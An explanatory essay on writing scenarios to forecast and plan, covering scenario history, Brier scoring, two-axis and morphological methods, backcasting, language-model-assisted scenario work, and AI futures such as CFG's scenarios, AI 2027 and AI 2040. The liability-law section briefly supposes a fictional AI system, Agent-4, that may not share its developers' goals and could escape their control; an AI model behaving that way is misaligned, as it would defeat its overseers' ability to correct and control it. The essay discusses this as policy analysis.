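# Writing Concrete Scenarios to Forecast and Plan: Benefits, Pitfalls and Evidence

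## What a scenario is and what it is used for

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, as a sequence of events. Military planners, oil companies, climate researchers and emergency services write them, and in the last few years people worried or excited about advanced AI have written many more. Some authors write a scenario as a prediction, while others write one to test whether a plan would survive it and would be surprised if it came true. The same text can serve either purpose, which is one reason people disagree so much about whether scenarios work.

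### One strike, told three ways

A hypothetical retailer brings in most of its goods through one container port. The dockworkers' contract there runs out next June, and the retailer wants to know about a possible strike.

A forecaster gives a probability, such as a 30 per cent chance that a strike will close the port to container ships for at least seven consecutive days before the end of next year.

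An analyst instead writes a story in which talks open in March and stall over the employer's plan for automated cranes. The contract lapses in June, the dockworkers carry on under the old terms through July, and the union calls a strike for 9 August, when the autumn stock is already at sea. The port stays shut for eleven days. Ships divert to a smaller harbour up the coast, where the lorry park jams within three days. The strike ends when the employer postpones the cranes for two years.

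A planning team adds two other stories to that strike story. In one, the two sides renew the contract early and trade grows until the port has no free berths. In the other, a recession leaves the union with no leverage and the shipping lines drop the port from their routes. The team asks how each future would affect the retailer's plan to sell its second warehouse, without assigning probabilities.

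The analyst's story is a best-guess scenario, a single detailed story of the course of events its author finds most likely, or as likely as any other she could write in equal detail. The planning team has a scenario set, several contrasting scenarios that together cover the important uncertainties, usually without probabilities. All three accounts include the same strike, but they should be judged by quite different standards.

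Neither a single strike nor a quiet year can show that a 30 per cent forecast was wrong, but the forecaster's record over many questions can. Judging that record requires questions whose answers nobody can dispute afterwards. Such questions pass what Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, call the "clairvoyance test", meaning that a genuine clairvoyant could answer them without asking what the questioner meant. "Will labour relations at the port get worse?" fails the test because it doesn't define "worse".

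The best-guess scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, because every added detail is one more thing that can fail to happen. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that two things together cannot be more probable than either alone. It would be silly to mark the scenario false because the strike began on 16 August. A fairer test is to check, piece by piece, whether it came closer on the cause, the order of events and the rough timing than other scenarios people could have written at the time, or than assuming that next year would look like this one.

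The team writes a set of scenarios knowing that most of them will not happen. The set fails if the real future differs from everything the team considered in a way that matters to the warehouse, or if the scenarios are so alike that any plan would work in all of them.

Specialists in futures studies often use the word "scenario" only for a story that belongs to a set. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. The most common was "future", with 85 uses, followed by "description", "possible" and "plausible". They combined the most frequent terms into a definition of a scenario as a plausible narrative about a future context that lies largely outside its users' control and belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. By this definition, the analyst's single strike story is not a scenario. But the requirement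 of a set accounts for only about a fifth of the vocabulary they analysed, and one of the oldest definitions doesn't include it. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events" that draw attention to causes and decision points, which covers both single stories and sets.

### Four purposes

People write scenarios to predict, to widen the range of futures that someone considers, to test plans, and to persuade or inform readers.

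An author who is predicting wants readers to expect something like what the story describes. An author who is trying to widen the range of futures readers consider only needs them to stop treating a possibility as absurd. A team testing a plan assumes the scenario's future happens and works out how the plan would fare, so that future must be possible and must strain the plan, but it need not be likely.

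The Mont Fleur scenarios show how scenarios can be used to persuade and inform. A group of South African politicians, activists, academics and business people wrote them in the early 1990s, as apartheid was ending, as four stories about their country between 1992 and 2002. *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios* (Hughes, 2011) describes three that ended badly through political and economic failures and a fourth, "Flight of the Flamingos", that combined an inclusive settlement with cautious economic policy and ended in long-term growth. The participants differed over many details but found a good deal of agreement on what success would require, and they published the stories so that other South Africans could follow their reasoning. The project was mostly about reaching and sharing this understanding, rather than predicting which story would come true.

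Scenarios are used for prediction less often than outsiders tend to assume. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios and found five main aims, none of which was accurate prediction: gathering the needs and values of the people affected, helping marginalised groups imagine their own technologies, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating threats, and exploring how people might react to a product before its launch. *Scenario success criteria* (Bradfield, 2012) distilled three criteria from the literature on business scenarios, which also leave out accurate prediction: understanding the causes at work, changing how leaders think, and improving decisions and strategy.

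Much of the quarrel about scenarios comes from judging work done for one of these purposes by the standard of another. Forecasting specialists long treated scenarios as poor forecasts. Bradfield notes that one group of writers called them "visionary forecasts" in 1971, and that a leading forecasting textbook, by Spyros Makridakis and Steven Wheelwright, left them out until its fifth edition in 1985, then placed them near science fiction. Scenario planners reply that they were never forecasting. They also complain that a probability gives a planner very little information, and Scoblic and Tetlock partly agree. For example, even a good estimate of the chance that Vladimir Putin leaves power within two years doesn't show what his departure would mean for relations with the United States.

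In 2020 RAND, the American research organisation, ended a report on Chinese strategy with four scenarios for China some thirty years on: triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock object that futures covering rise, fall and everything in between give a policymaker little to act on. Their objection has some force even if the scenarios are meant to test plans rather than to forecast. A plan that holds up in all four is worth having, but few plans do so at a price anyone will pay. Somebody therefore has to decide how much to spend preparing for an imploding China as against a triumphant one, and that decision involves a judgement of probability, whether or not anyone writes it down.

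Readers may also ignore the label and come away from a vivid account of the August strike thinking the strike more likely. And saying "this is not a prediction" lets an author claim foresight if the port closes and call the story an exercise if it stays open. The remedy is for authors to state the scenario's purpose, and what would count as failure, before the events.

### From RAND to AI

People have imagined futures since the first utopias, and nineteenth-century Prussian strategists wrote outlines that closely resemble modern scenarios. Modern scenario writing began after the Second World War in two places that faced different problems.

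One was RAND, which grew out of a 1946 project of the US Air Force and the Douglas Aircraft Company. Its analysts hoped to plan for nuclear war with the statistical methods that had served the Allies well in battle. In their first attempt, as Scoblic and Tetlock retell it, they recommended sending a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers without bombs. The country lacked the fissile material to arm the planes, and the model was meant to find a way to swamp Soviet air defences, without counting the pilots' lives. Kahn, a physicist and mathematician at RAND in the 1950s, concluded that planners would have to make up experience where none existed. He wrote scenarios, including stories of accidental nuclear war, to serve as "ersatz experience" and artificial case histories. The word "scenario" came from the film business. According to one account that Spaniol and Rowland repeat, the humorist Leo Rosten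 suggested it because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough, and Kahn liked it because it emphasised making a story rather than forecasting.

The other place was Paris, where the philosopher Gaston Berger founded the Centre d'Etudes Prospectives in 1957. His approach, *la prospective*, started from the view that a society partly makes its own future. Pierre Massé brought the method into the national economic plan for 1960 to 1965. While the American analysts asked how their country should respond to things it did not control, above all the Soviet Union, the French asked what France should become and how to get there. Hughes attributes this difference to the users, since a government planning its own territory has far more influence over the outcome than an air force watching an adversary. The difference also explains why French scenarios were so often meant to persuade, because many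 people had to consent to a desirable future before anyone could build it.

Business took up the practice through Royal Dutch Shell, where Pierre Wack adapted Kahn's approach. In 1972 he showed senior managers scenarios that included a sharp rise in the oil price, and one came a year later. Other companies quickly followed, and Bradfield cites survey estimates that almost half of the thousand largest American industrial firms were using scenarios by the early 1980s. Shell's method spread so widely that most practitioners do not know that more than two dozen others exist, as Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) complain in *The Current State of Scenario Development*.

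Scenario writers have recently turned to AI. In the sample Barnett and colleagues reviewed, computing researchers published about two scenario papers a year from 2015 to 2020 and fifteen in 2024. Of the 59 papers, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later. Most of this is academic work with modest aims. The AI scenarios that drew public attention are instead long narratives that attach dates to events, such as *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. They resemble the analyst's strike story more than Shell's sets of scenarios, so they again raise the question of how to score a story about the future.

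### Putting numbers on a belief

The 30 per cent is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly the forecaster expects a strike, on a scale where 0 is impossible and 100 per cent is certain. It cannot be the frequency of this particular event, because the dockworkers' contract will expire only once, next June. Someone who believes 30 per cent should regard a bet on a strike at seven to three against as fair. Henry Kissinger used the same comparison in 1973 when he said, according to an article in Lawfare, that policymaking means "making complicated bets about the future" and that he would like to have the odds.

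Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. Suppose that contracts have run out twenty times at similar ports, and that on five of those occasions a strike closed the port for a week or more. The base rate is 25 per cent, and our forecaster moved up to 30 because of the cranes. Choosing what counts as comparable takes judgement (only ports with automation disputes? only this union?), and for some questions there is almost nothing to count. A person can still hold a degree of belief about an event that has never happened, and will act on one in any case, so scenario planners go too far when they argue, as they often have, that unprecedented events have no probabilities at all. But the forecaster then has no base rate to start from. Even when a question is well posed, a base rate helps only in the short term.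 Scoblic and Tetlock report that the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, which is about where many scenarios begin.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30 per cent chance, about thirty of them should happen. Experts often do worse than this. In Tetlock's study of political experts, published in 2005, events that they had called certain happened only 80 per cent of the time.

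The Brier score puts a price on such errors. For a yes-or-no question, write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. If the port closes, the forecast of 0.30 scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49, and if it stays open, (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. One such score means little, so forecasters average over many questions. Take ten events that Tetlock's experts called certain, of which eight happened. The eight score 0 and the two misses score 1 each, for an average of 0.20. Had the experts said 80 per cent each time, the eight would have scored 0.04 and the two 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Admitting doubt would have improved their score without their learning anything new about the world. Saying 50 per cent to everything earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add in the squared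 error on the "no" side as well, which doubles all these figures.)

A forecaster who answers 25 per cent for every port may be perfectly calibrated but no help in telling a dangerous port from a safe one. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell them apart. Researchers can compute it for large numbers of forecasts, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) drew on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts.

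Nobody has a collection like that for scenarios, so it is hard to answer the central question of whether imagining specific futures makes people judge and plan better. Researchers can measure the effect on judgement by having people write or read a scenario, asking them for probabilities, and checking whether their Brier scores improve or get worse. The effect on planning is harder to measure. Suppose the retailer reads the three port stories and keeps its second warehouse, and then no strike comes. It has paid for a building it did not need, but the decision may still have been right, because its merit depends partly on what would have happened in the futures that did not occur.

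## How scenarios are built

The retailer's planning team wrote three stories about the port: a strike, a boom and a recession. It could have written thousands of others, about a fire, a new owner or a silted channel. The method a team uses determines which few it writes. Some teams list what might vary and then combine the possibilities. Others start from today or a chosen future year and fill in the events from there.

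### Two axes and four stories

Shell popularized the best-known method, which specialists call intuitive logics because participants rely on their own reasoning about causes rather than on a formal model. A team first settles whose decision the scenarios should inform. It then lists the driving forces, meaning anything that could change how that decision turns out, and separates those whose course is almost certain from those whose course is uncertain. Every story includes the almost certain forces. The team then picks the two most important uncertain forces, draws them as crossing axes, and writes a story for each of the four quadrants.

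At the port, the contract's expiry date is near-certain, and so is the length of the quay for the next few years. If the team's axes are whether the dockworkers strike and whether trade grows or shrinks, three of the quadrants roughly match the stories it already has. The fourth is a strike during a recession, which the team never wrote because it assumed that a union has no leverage in a slump. The assumption may be wrong, because dockworkers who expect to lose their jobs anyway risk little by striking. The team might never have considered them without an empty quadrant to fill.

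The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, completed a set of AI scenarios in April 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* presents them along two axes. The first is the speed of progress. Either automated research drives AI quickly towards autonomous, general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is whether one dominant actor develops the most advanced AI or several compete. CFG expects even existing systems to change work and institutions as more people adopt them, so it treats some disruption as near-certain and includes no business-as-usual scenario.

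For the gradual, decentralised quadrant of this grid, a writer might imagine that companies run out of good training data, investors lose patience, and cheap models spread to phones and small firms. In the gradual, centralised quadrant, agents get better at office work but still need supervision, and the few companies that can afford the computing power end up controlling them. If progress is fast and decentralised, several developers, probably in rival countries, automate AI research within months of one another. If it is fast and centralised, one developer pulls so far ahead that nobody else's plans matter much.

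CFG's Plateau and Big AI scenarios fit the two gradual quadrants fairly well, and its Arms Race fits the fast, decentralised one. That leaves one quadrant for both Diplomacy and Takeoff. AI advances quickly at first in both, but in Diplomacy a major AI incident sharply slows the training of larger models. Neither axis measures how the world responds to an accident, so a team that kept to the grid would have had to drop one of these scenarios or put two in the same quadrant.

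This method most often goes wrong in the choice of axes. Factors the team leaves off the axes tend to stay the same in all four stories, or to follow automatically from the two it chose. The axes may also depend on each other. If automated research speeds up a developer's own work, the first developer to automate research should pull ahead of the rest, so fast progress would tend to bring centralisation. The fast, decentralised quadrant then needs a special explanation, such as theft or the free release of powerful models. When the two axes are closely linked, two of the quadrants are nearly impossible and the team effectively has only one axis.

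*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) also criticises the workshops in which teams usually build scenarios. Participants consider only as many factors as they have time for, and they normally finish with three to five stories. They may favour futures that feel familiar. Scenario planning is supposed to correct that habit, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Few organisations have the resources to repeat the exercise whenever conditions change.

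The same paper collects the tests that planners apply to a finished set of scenarios. Each story should be possible, internally consistent and relevant to the decision, and it should contradict something the organisation expects. The stories should also differ in structure, rather than being variations on one base case. For the retailer, strikes of five, eleven and twenty days would fail that last test because they differ only in length.

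### Combining many variables

Morphological analysis lets a team keep more than two uncertainties. The team lists several variables, gives each a few possible values, and treats every way of choosing one value per variable as a candidate scenario. It then strikes out pairs of values that cannot go together and chooses from the combinations that survive. A small version for the port might look like this:

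| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Contract talks | early deal, long delay, strike |
| Trade | growing, steady, falling |
| Automated cranes | installed, postponed |
| Shipping lines | stay, leave |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The team decides that the shipping lines would not leave while trade was growing, which removes six, and that the employer would not install cranes while trade was falling, which removes another six and leaves 24. It also rules out an early deal combined with new cranes, because the union objects to the cranes. Six combinations include both, but three of those were already removed, so 21 remain.

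All of these excluded combinations are logically possible. For example, the employer might get the union to accept the cranes by offering a large pay rise, but a team that has ruled out that pair will never consider that future. People using this method often call a combination inconsistent when they just find it hard to believe.

When there are many variables, checking pairs of answers for conflicts takes much less work than checking every full combination. CFG, which built its scenarios by morphological analysis and used two axes only to present them, began with 25 variables. If each had been a yes-or-no question, there would have been 33,554,432 combinations but only 1,200 pairs of answers to check. CFG also looked at some triplets, because checking pairs can miss a conflict that appears only when three answers are combined.

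It cut the list to nine by dropping variables that it thought acted mainly through the others, such as a global recession, and variables that mostly followed from them, such as job losses. The nine that remained were:

- reliable AI agents that can do common office tasks
- automated AI research
- guardrails that prevent large-scale misuse
- a method of alignment (making AI systems share their developers' goals) that still works when humans can no longer check the systems' output
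- a narrow American lead over China
- a clear front-runner among developers
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- a government-backed race between the US and China
- a binding multilateral safety agreement

CFG defined a threshold for each of nine yes-or-no variables, which together give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Automated research, for example, counts as achieved when AI agents could make the entire research process at least three times faster. The agreement must include at least twenty countries or regions, among them the US, the EU and China.

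CFG describes four exclusions. One removes every future with a government-backed race but no automated research, on the view that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without the gains from such research. That is a judgement about politics, and a reader could reasonably dispute it. Another removes futures in which alignment fails but AI never automates research, since failure matters less there. A third removes powerful open-weight models that nobody misuses. CFG accepts that this might well happen, but considers the dangerous case more useful to policymakers. (Its write-up labels this exclusion with the setting for inadequate guardrails, which is the case it meant to keep.)

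The remaining exclusion comes closest to a contradiction. It combines a front-runner at least a year ahead of every competitor with a leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Both can be true if an international project is in front, so CFG excluded the combination only where there is no multilateral agreement. Read literally, though, the rule also excludes the future in which a Chinese developer leads everyone by a year.

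Together, the four exclusions eliminate 302 of the 512 combinations, leaving 210. CFG then used its judgement to merge or ignore combinations until it had about ten main narratives, considering which differences would matter to a policymaker and trying not to overwhelm readers. Anyone can check the count of 210, but another team could choose a different ten narratives from the same combinations.

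Because many of the narratives began alike, CFG wrote five scenarios with two endings each. Each pair of endings shares an opening that covers a few years, then splits at a distinctive event. In Plateau, the event is the result of a huge training run that a fictional company, FrontierAI, starts in early 2027. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains, AI shares crash, and people settle into using cheap, useful tools. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and by December outsiders have broken its safeguards and started a wave of automated hacking. This second ending is hard to reconcile with the scenario's opening assumption that AI capabilities hit a hard ceiling.

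Twenty outside experts reviewed the drafts, and some of their comments changed the scenarios. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers described a long stand-off in which governments avoid direct confrontation, so CFG kept both as endings to Arms Race. The team decided against giving the scenarios probabilities because it wanted readers to take each possibility seriously and study the decisions that might lead there.

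### Writing forward from the present

Forward writing starts with a description of the world today. The author works out what each important actor would do over the next few months or year, given what it wants and knows at that point, adds those actions to the story, and repeats the process until the story reaches its end date. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* this way. The analyst wrote her strike story similarly. Once talks stall in the spring, she has to work out what the shipping lines do about the ships they are scheduling for August, a question she could skip if she were filling in a quadrant labelled "strike, growing trade".

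*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes an attempt to have a group write scenarios about AI. In the first session, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans. In the second, participants read, discussed and revised one another's scenarios in groups of three. In the third, the groups talked freely and made more revisions before a short round of feedback.

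For the group discussions, the organisers asked readers to imagine that a colleague's scenario had come true up to a given stage, and then to say when they would expect ASI to arrive. They asked similar questions about the chance that humans would lose control of their future and the chance that things would go well. These questions help people see where they disagree. Suppose the second stage of a colleague's scenario has AI agents doing most programming by next year. One reader might think this very unlikely but agree that ASI would be close if it happened. Another might think it quite likely and still expect ASI to take decades. Both disagree with the author, but about different things, and asking all three for a single date would not reveal that.

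Twenty-three people filled in the feedback survey, and nearly all thought the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally got more from the writing than from the discussion, so the organisers suggested that a future workshop might spend much more of its time on writing. Eli, one of the organisers, thought the event was valuable mostly because it got people to do something they already wanted to do.

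Romeo Dean and a co-organiser later ran a modified version for AISST, a student group on AI safety at Harvard. Participants spent two hours reading and talking, then four hours alternating between silent writing and small-group discussion. The organisers no longer had participants make forecasts about one another's scenarios, and thought this improved the workshop. They also asked everyone to predict scores on seven AI benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do), so that they could later mark part of each scenario right or wrong. Seven was too many for the time available, and the organisers would have preferred about three.

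This is encouraging, but most of these people presumably came because they liked the idea, and enjoying an exercise is weak evidence that it improves forecasts.

A common weakness of forward writing is that it follows a single path. At each step the author tends to choose the most natural next event, and many such steps usually lead to a future much like the present with more of everything. Mistakes also accumulate, because each stage builds on the ones before it. If the employer in the strike story would really have dropped the cranes in May, everything after May describes a situation that never arises.

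### Working back from an end

In backcasting, the team fixes an end state and a date, then works back to the present by asking at each step what must have been true shortly before. Suppose the retailer's board wants no single port to handle more than 40 per cent of its imports in five years' time. A second port would then have to be taking regular deliveries by the fourth year. The retailer would need a warehouse near that port by the third year, so it would have to start looking for a site next year. It would also have a reason to reconsider selling the second warehouse.

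The French planners who developed *la prospective* reasoned backward from a future outcome. A team can also use this method for disasters, by starting from an outcome it wants to avoid and looking for what would have to go wrong.

With enough ingenuity, people can find a path to almost any end state, so finding one is weak evidence that the end is likely. The chain may also depend on someone acting against their own interests. The retailer's plan, for example, works only if the second port wants the business and the shipping lines are willing to call there. Writers can check for this by reading the finished chain forwards and asking at each step why the actor would take it. CFG's team mixed the two directions in its drafts, writing each scenario year by year but already knowing which narrative the events had to produce.

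Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe something close to backcasting in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*. At a one-day workshop in February 2025 at Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create highly skilled jobs or that it would displace workers on a large scale. Each group mapped a sequence of events that could plausibly lead to a specified set of outcomes by 2040. The company's strategy ran only to 2030, but the organisers chose a later date to encourage broader thinking. They then merged the maps that shared themes or led to similar outcomes.

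### What language models and other software add

Language models have made writing scenarios much less work. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* reports that 63 per cent of the 167 foresight experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum and the OECD in mid-2025 said they used AI to develop scenarios. A 2024 project on the future of journalism involved more than 1,000 contributors and took more than six months. *A Human-written Preface* (2025) describes how AI agents took over the work the following year.

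Ramirez and colleagues illustrate a faster procedure with two exercises, Unum's and one at Fazer, a Finnish food company. Both companies began with the "ghost scenario", the article's term for the unwritten future that a company's current strategy assumes. Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 such assumptions. By the end of March 2024, twenty senior staff had met for two days to work on eight of them, and the planners analysed the results further with language models. Within two months of starting, they had about half a dozen futures, a few of which they later dropped. In one future, climate change badly damages the crops that Fazer depends on and the countermeasures fail. Before the exercise, the company had treated climate change mainly as a reason to reduce its own emissions.

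At Unum, the strategy team used language models to find sources on 15 topics before the workshop, then read the sources themselves. The workshop produced scenarios based on two uncertainties: whether AI would displace workers or create skilled jobs, and how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. There were four final scenarios, counting the ghost, so the set looked a lot like the traditional grid. A language model turned the scenarios into accounts of life in Britain in 2040, and the team used AI to make three-minute videos from those accounts. The team began in January 2025 and showed the set to executives in March.

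The article estimates that AI halved the time needed to produce the narratives and videos at Fazer and reduced it by 40 per cent at Unum. These figures are the authors' own estimates and exclude the interviews and workshops. Two of the four authors are managers at the companies. Both companies judged the results good enough to put before senior management. One prompt Fazer found helpful was "Make this alternative future description more captivating", but making a description more captivating doesn't necessarily make it more plausible. Fazer's team also asked the model for reasons why the future might not happen and had outside experts review the drafts.

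Other researchers have tried to measure the quality of scenarios, mostly by asking people for their opinions. *The Time Machine* (Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to generate scenarios in six trials with 222 participants. With suitable prompts, more than 70 per cent of the scenarios led to discussion, and over half contained new ideas. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used an OpenAI model to write 8,356 scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Workers rated 450 of them, giving an average of 3.70 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.62 for how far someone could act on them. A second language model rated the whole collection and gave lower scores of 3.38 and 3.37. The workers' scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the same workers would rate scenarios written by a person.

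Persson, Amann and colleagues, in *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, combined morphological analysis with ChatGPT at a municipal energy and waste company in Borås, Sweden. Their table had seven themes and allowed 288 combinations. Two groups of managers each chose one trend per theme. While the managers listened to a presentation, a facilitator gave their choices to ChatGPT, which wrote a story for each group. The two stories were similar in style. ChatGPT also described as good something that some managers had considered bad, which started a useful argument.

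Six of the ten participants answered the survey afterwards, and three of them thought the scenario they had helped to create captured the future best. With four scenarios to choose from, people picking at random would have chosen their own about a quarter of the time. Persson and colleagues took the result as a sign that creating a scenario does not bias people towards it, but six answers are too few to show whether it does.

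A fairer test would give the same question to teams with and without a language model and compare the results. Wu sets out hypotheses for such a comparison among managers, although the hypothesis about saving time is about how efficient managers think the process is.

Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, which generates scenarios with a logic solver rather than a language model, and, unusually, they compared its output with later events. Polyscene works like a mechanical version of forward writing. An analyst enters the present situation, the possible events, what each event requires and changes, and what each actor wants. The program then searches all chains of events up to a chosen length. It rejects a chain if an actor does something that neither serves its goals nor responds to anyone, or if an event is unconnected to the rest of the story. It returns one story for each distinct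 end state it can reach. These stories read less fluently than a language model's, but they cannot break the analyst's rules. Abdelwahed and colleagues note that stories from language models are often inconsistent.

The program started from 1 January 2021 with six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Each of the 15 pairs could be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible combinations. Using chains of up to five events, the program reached eight of these combinations. Five pairs went to war in at least one of the eight. Three of those five pairs fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs did.

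This is less impressive than it sounds, because the designers wrote the rules after the wars had happened, although they used data from before 2021 for the starting position. They present the exercise as an illustration rather than an independent test. They counted even a two-day exchange of strikes as a war, and a newspaper reader in 2021 might well have named the same three pairs. The stories also differ in detail from what happened. In the program's simplest story of a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites and Iran then retaliated.

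The designers also tried the program on shipping routes, where its omissions are easier to see. For the Suez Canal, it found that container ships might divert around Africa, as they did from December 2023, but the cause in its story was a blocked canal rather than attacks on ships. It missed the production stoppages that followed at Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin, because a story leading to a stoppage would have needed more than five events. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved one service's cargo across the country by rail. None of the program's stories included this, because the model did not contain a railway.

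## What writing out the details can reveal

People who write scenarios by hand also leave out railways. The argument for writing in detail is that they are more likely to notice the omission when they have to say where the cargo goes each month. Someone can believe for years that "trade will adapt to the drought" without asking where the cargo would go.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, turns this idea into a test for policies in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. "Scenario scrutiny" means trying to write a plausible story in which a proposal makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The group treats failure to write such a story as a serious warning, and success as meeting only a minimum standard. It compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimates that a construction firm submits with a bid, which help a client reject bad bids but don't by themselves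 win the firm the contract.

Scenario scrutiny starts with one proposal and looks for a future in which it helps, whereas scenario planning usually starts with the futures. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), for example, gives policymakers five futures in which to test their assumptions.

### A liability law, worked through

Strict liability would make an AI developer pay for harm its systems cause, even if it took reasonable care. This sounds sensible in the abstract, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will try harder to prevent them.

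The AI Futures Project imagines such a law in the world of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is using a system called Agent-4 internally to make its AI research fifty times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its goals. DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give DeepCent the lead.

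Suppose Congress had passed the law a year earlier. It might have kept OpenBrain from releasing something risky to the public, but it would barely change the managers' decision about Agent-4. Agent-4 hasn't yet harmed anyone, so nobody can sue. For the law to deter them, the managers would have to fear a future lawsuit more than they fear DeepCent. And if Agent-4 did escape their control, there might be no working court to hear the case.

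A supporter of the law can answer with a different story. Criminals use a public model to shut down several hospitals, the hospitals sue, and insurers won't cover the developer's next release until it has better safeguards. The law works in this story because the harm is visible and the courts still function. The group accepts answers like this. For modest policies, it also suggests starting from the future you expect, finding a version in which the policy matters, and asking how much you had to change to get there. The two sides are then arguing about whether criminals or runaway research are the bigger danger, which is more useful than arguing about whether liability is good.

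### Views with nothing specific in them

Writing out the details can reveal that a proposal is what the AI Futures Project calls an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes. Suppose a director of the retailer says that the company should make its supply chain "more resilient", and everyone agrees. The analyst asks what happens on 9 August, when the union calls a strike with the autumn stock at sea. The director might answer that the second warehouse will hold six weeks of stock, which is a policy his colleagues can cost. Without an answer, his proposal is only an applause light. The AI Futures Project's own example is a call for democratic, multinational development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. An author writing that future would have to decide which countries vote and what happens to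 a company that ignores them.

Goals can be just as empty. Many American strategies aim to beat China to AGI, and the group quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy the economic growth until China develops its own AGI. Someone who can't choose among these options hasn't worked out why the United States should try to win the race.

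Bad analogies tend to fail a few steps into the story. Earlier waves of automation created new jobs, so governments often propose retraining the workers that AI displaces. If a scenario has AI automate all office work and the accountants retrain as plumbers, its author has to ask how many plumbers the economy needs, and how soon automated researchers will build robots that can do plumbing. Earlier machines did not go on to automate the jobs that displaced workers moved into. But this objection depends on AI that can do nearly everything. Retraining might be quite sensible in a future like CFG's Plateau, where progress stalls.

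A person who can't supply details on the spot may just be bad at telling stories, and vague advice can be correct. The director was right to worry about relying on one port, even if he had no idea what to do about it.

### Beliefs that conflict on one timeline

A manager may plan to sell a warehouse in the spring and also expect to get through an August strike using the stock stored there. He may not notice the conflict until he puts both on a calendar.

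The AI Futures Project noticed a similar conflict while drafting its second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The *AI 2040* announcement calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

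The authors wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers. They realised that neither side could easily check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology, and they also changed their real policy priorities.

This is a good example of what a timeline can do, but it also shows that an author can fix one in a few sentences by adding a crash programme that might take engineers many years to carry out. Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and monitoring had not started or was not on track. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

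### How other people respond

Plans often fail because somebody reacts to them. The AI Futures Project therefore tells scenario writers to ask whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. For example, if two governments sign an AI treaty, the writer should expect both to look for ways to cheat.

This question affected the schedule in *Plan A*. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. It assumes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent of its computing power and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage. That is one reason the plan tries to solve the main safety problems before the secret project can catch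 up, rather than simply stopping AI for fifty years.

But leaders don't always act in their own interests. One reader of the group's proposal objected that Donald Trump's tariffs seemed to come from ego or whim. The group accepts such behaviour in a scenario if the author explains it.

The bigger problem is that *Plan A*, as Alexander describes it, assumes America makes only good decisions but requires its rivals to behave believably. Friedman objects that a stress test cannot assume the political change that the policy depends on. He argues that the terms most likely to attract Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are also the most likely to make Washington refuse. This seems right to me as a criticism of what the story can prove. The story tests whether the plan could work if America were willing, but gives little reason to think that America would be.

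### Considerations nobody was looking for

In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo says he learns things by writing scenarios. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. Going through each year made him ask what would happen once everyone was talking to chatbots. People would ask them about their feelings and opinions, companies might train them to give dull official answers, and users might then demand more personality. He says he wouldn't have thought of this otherwise.

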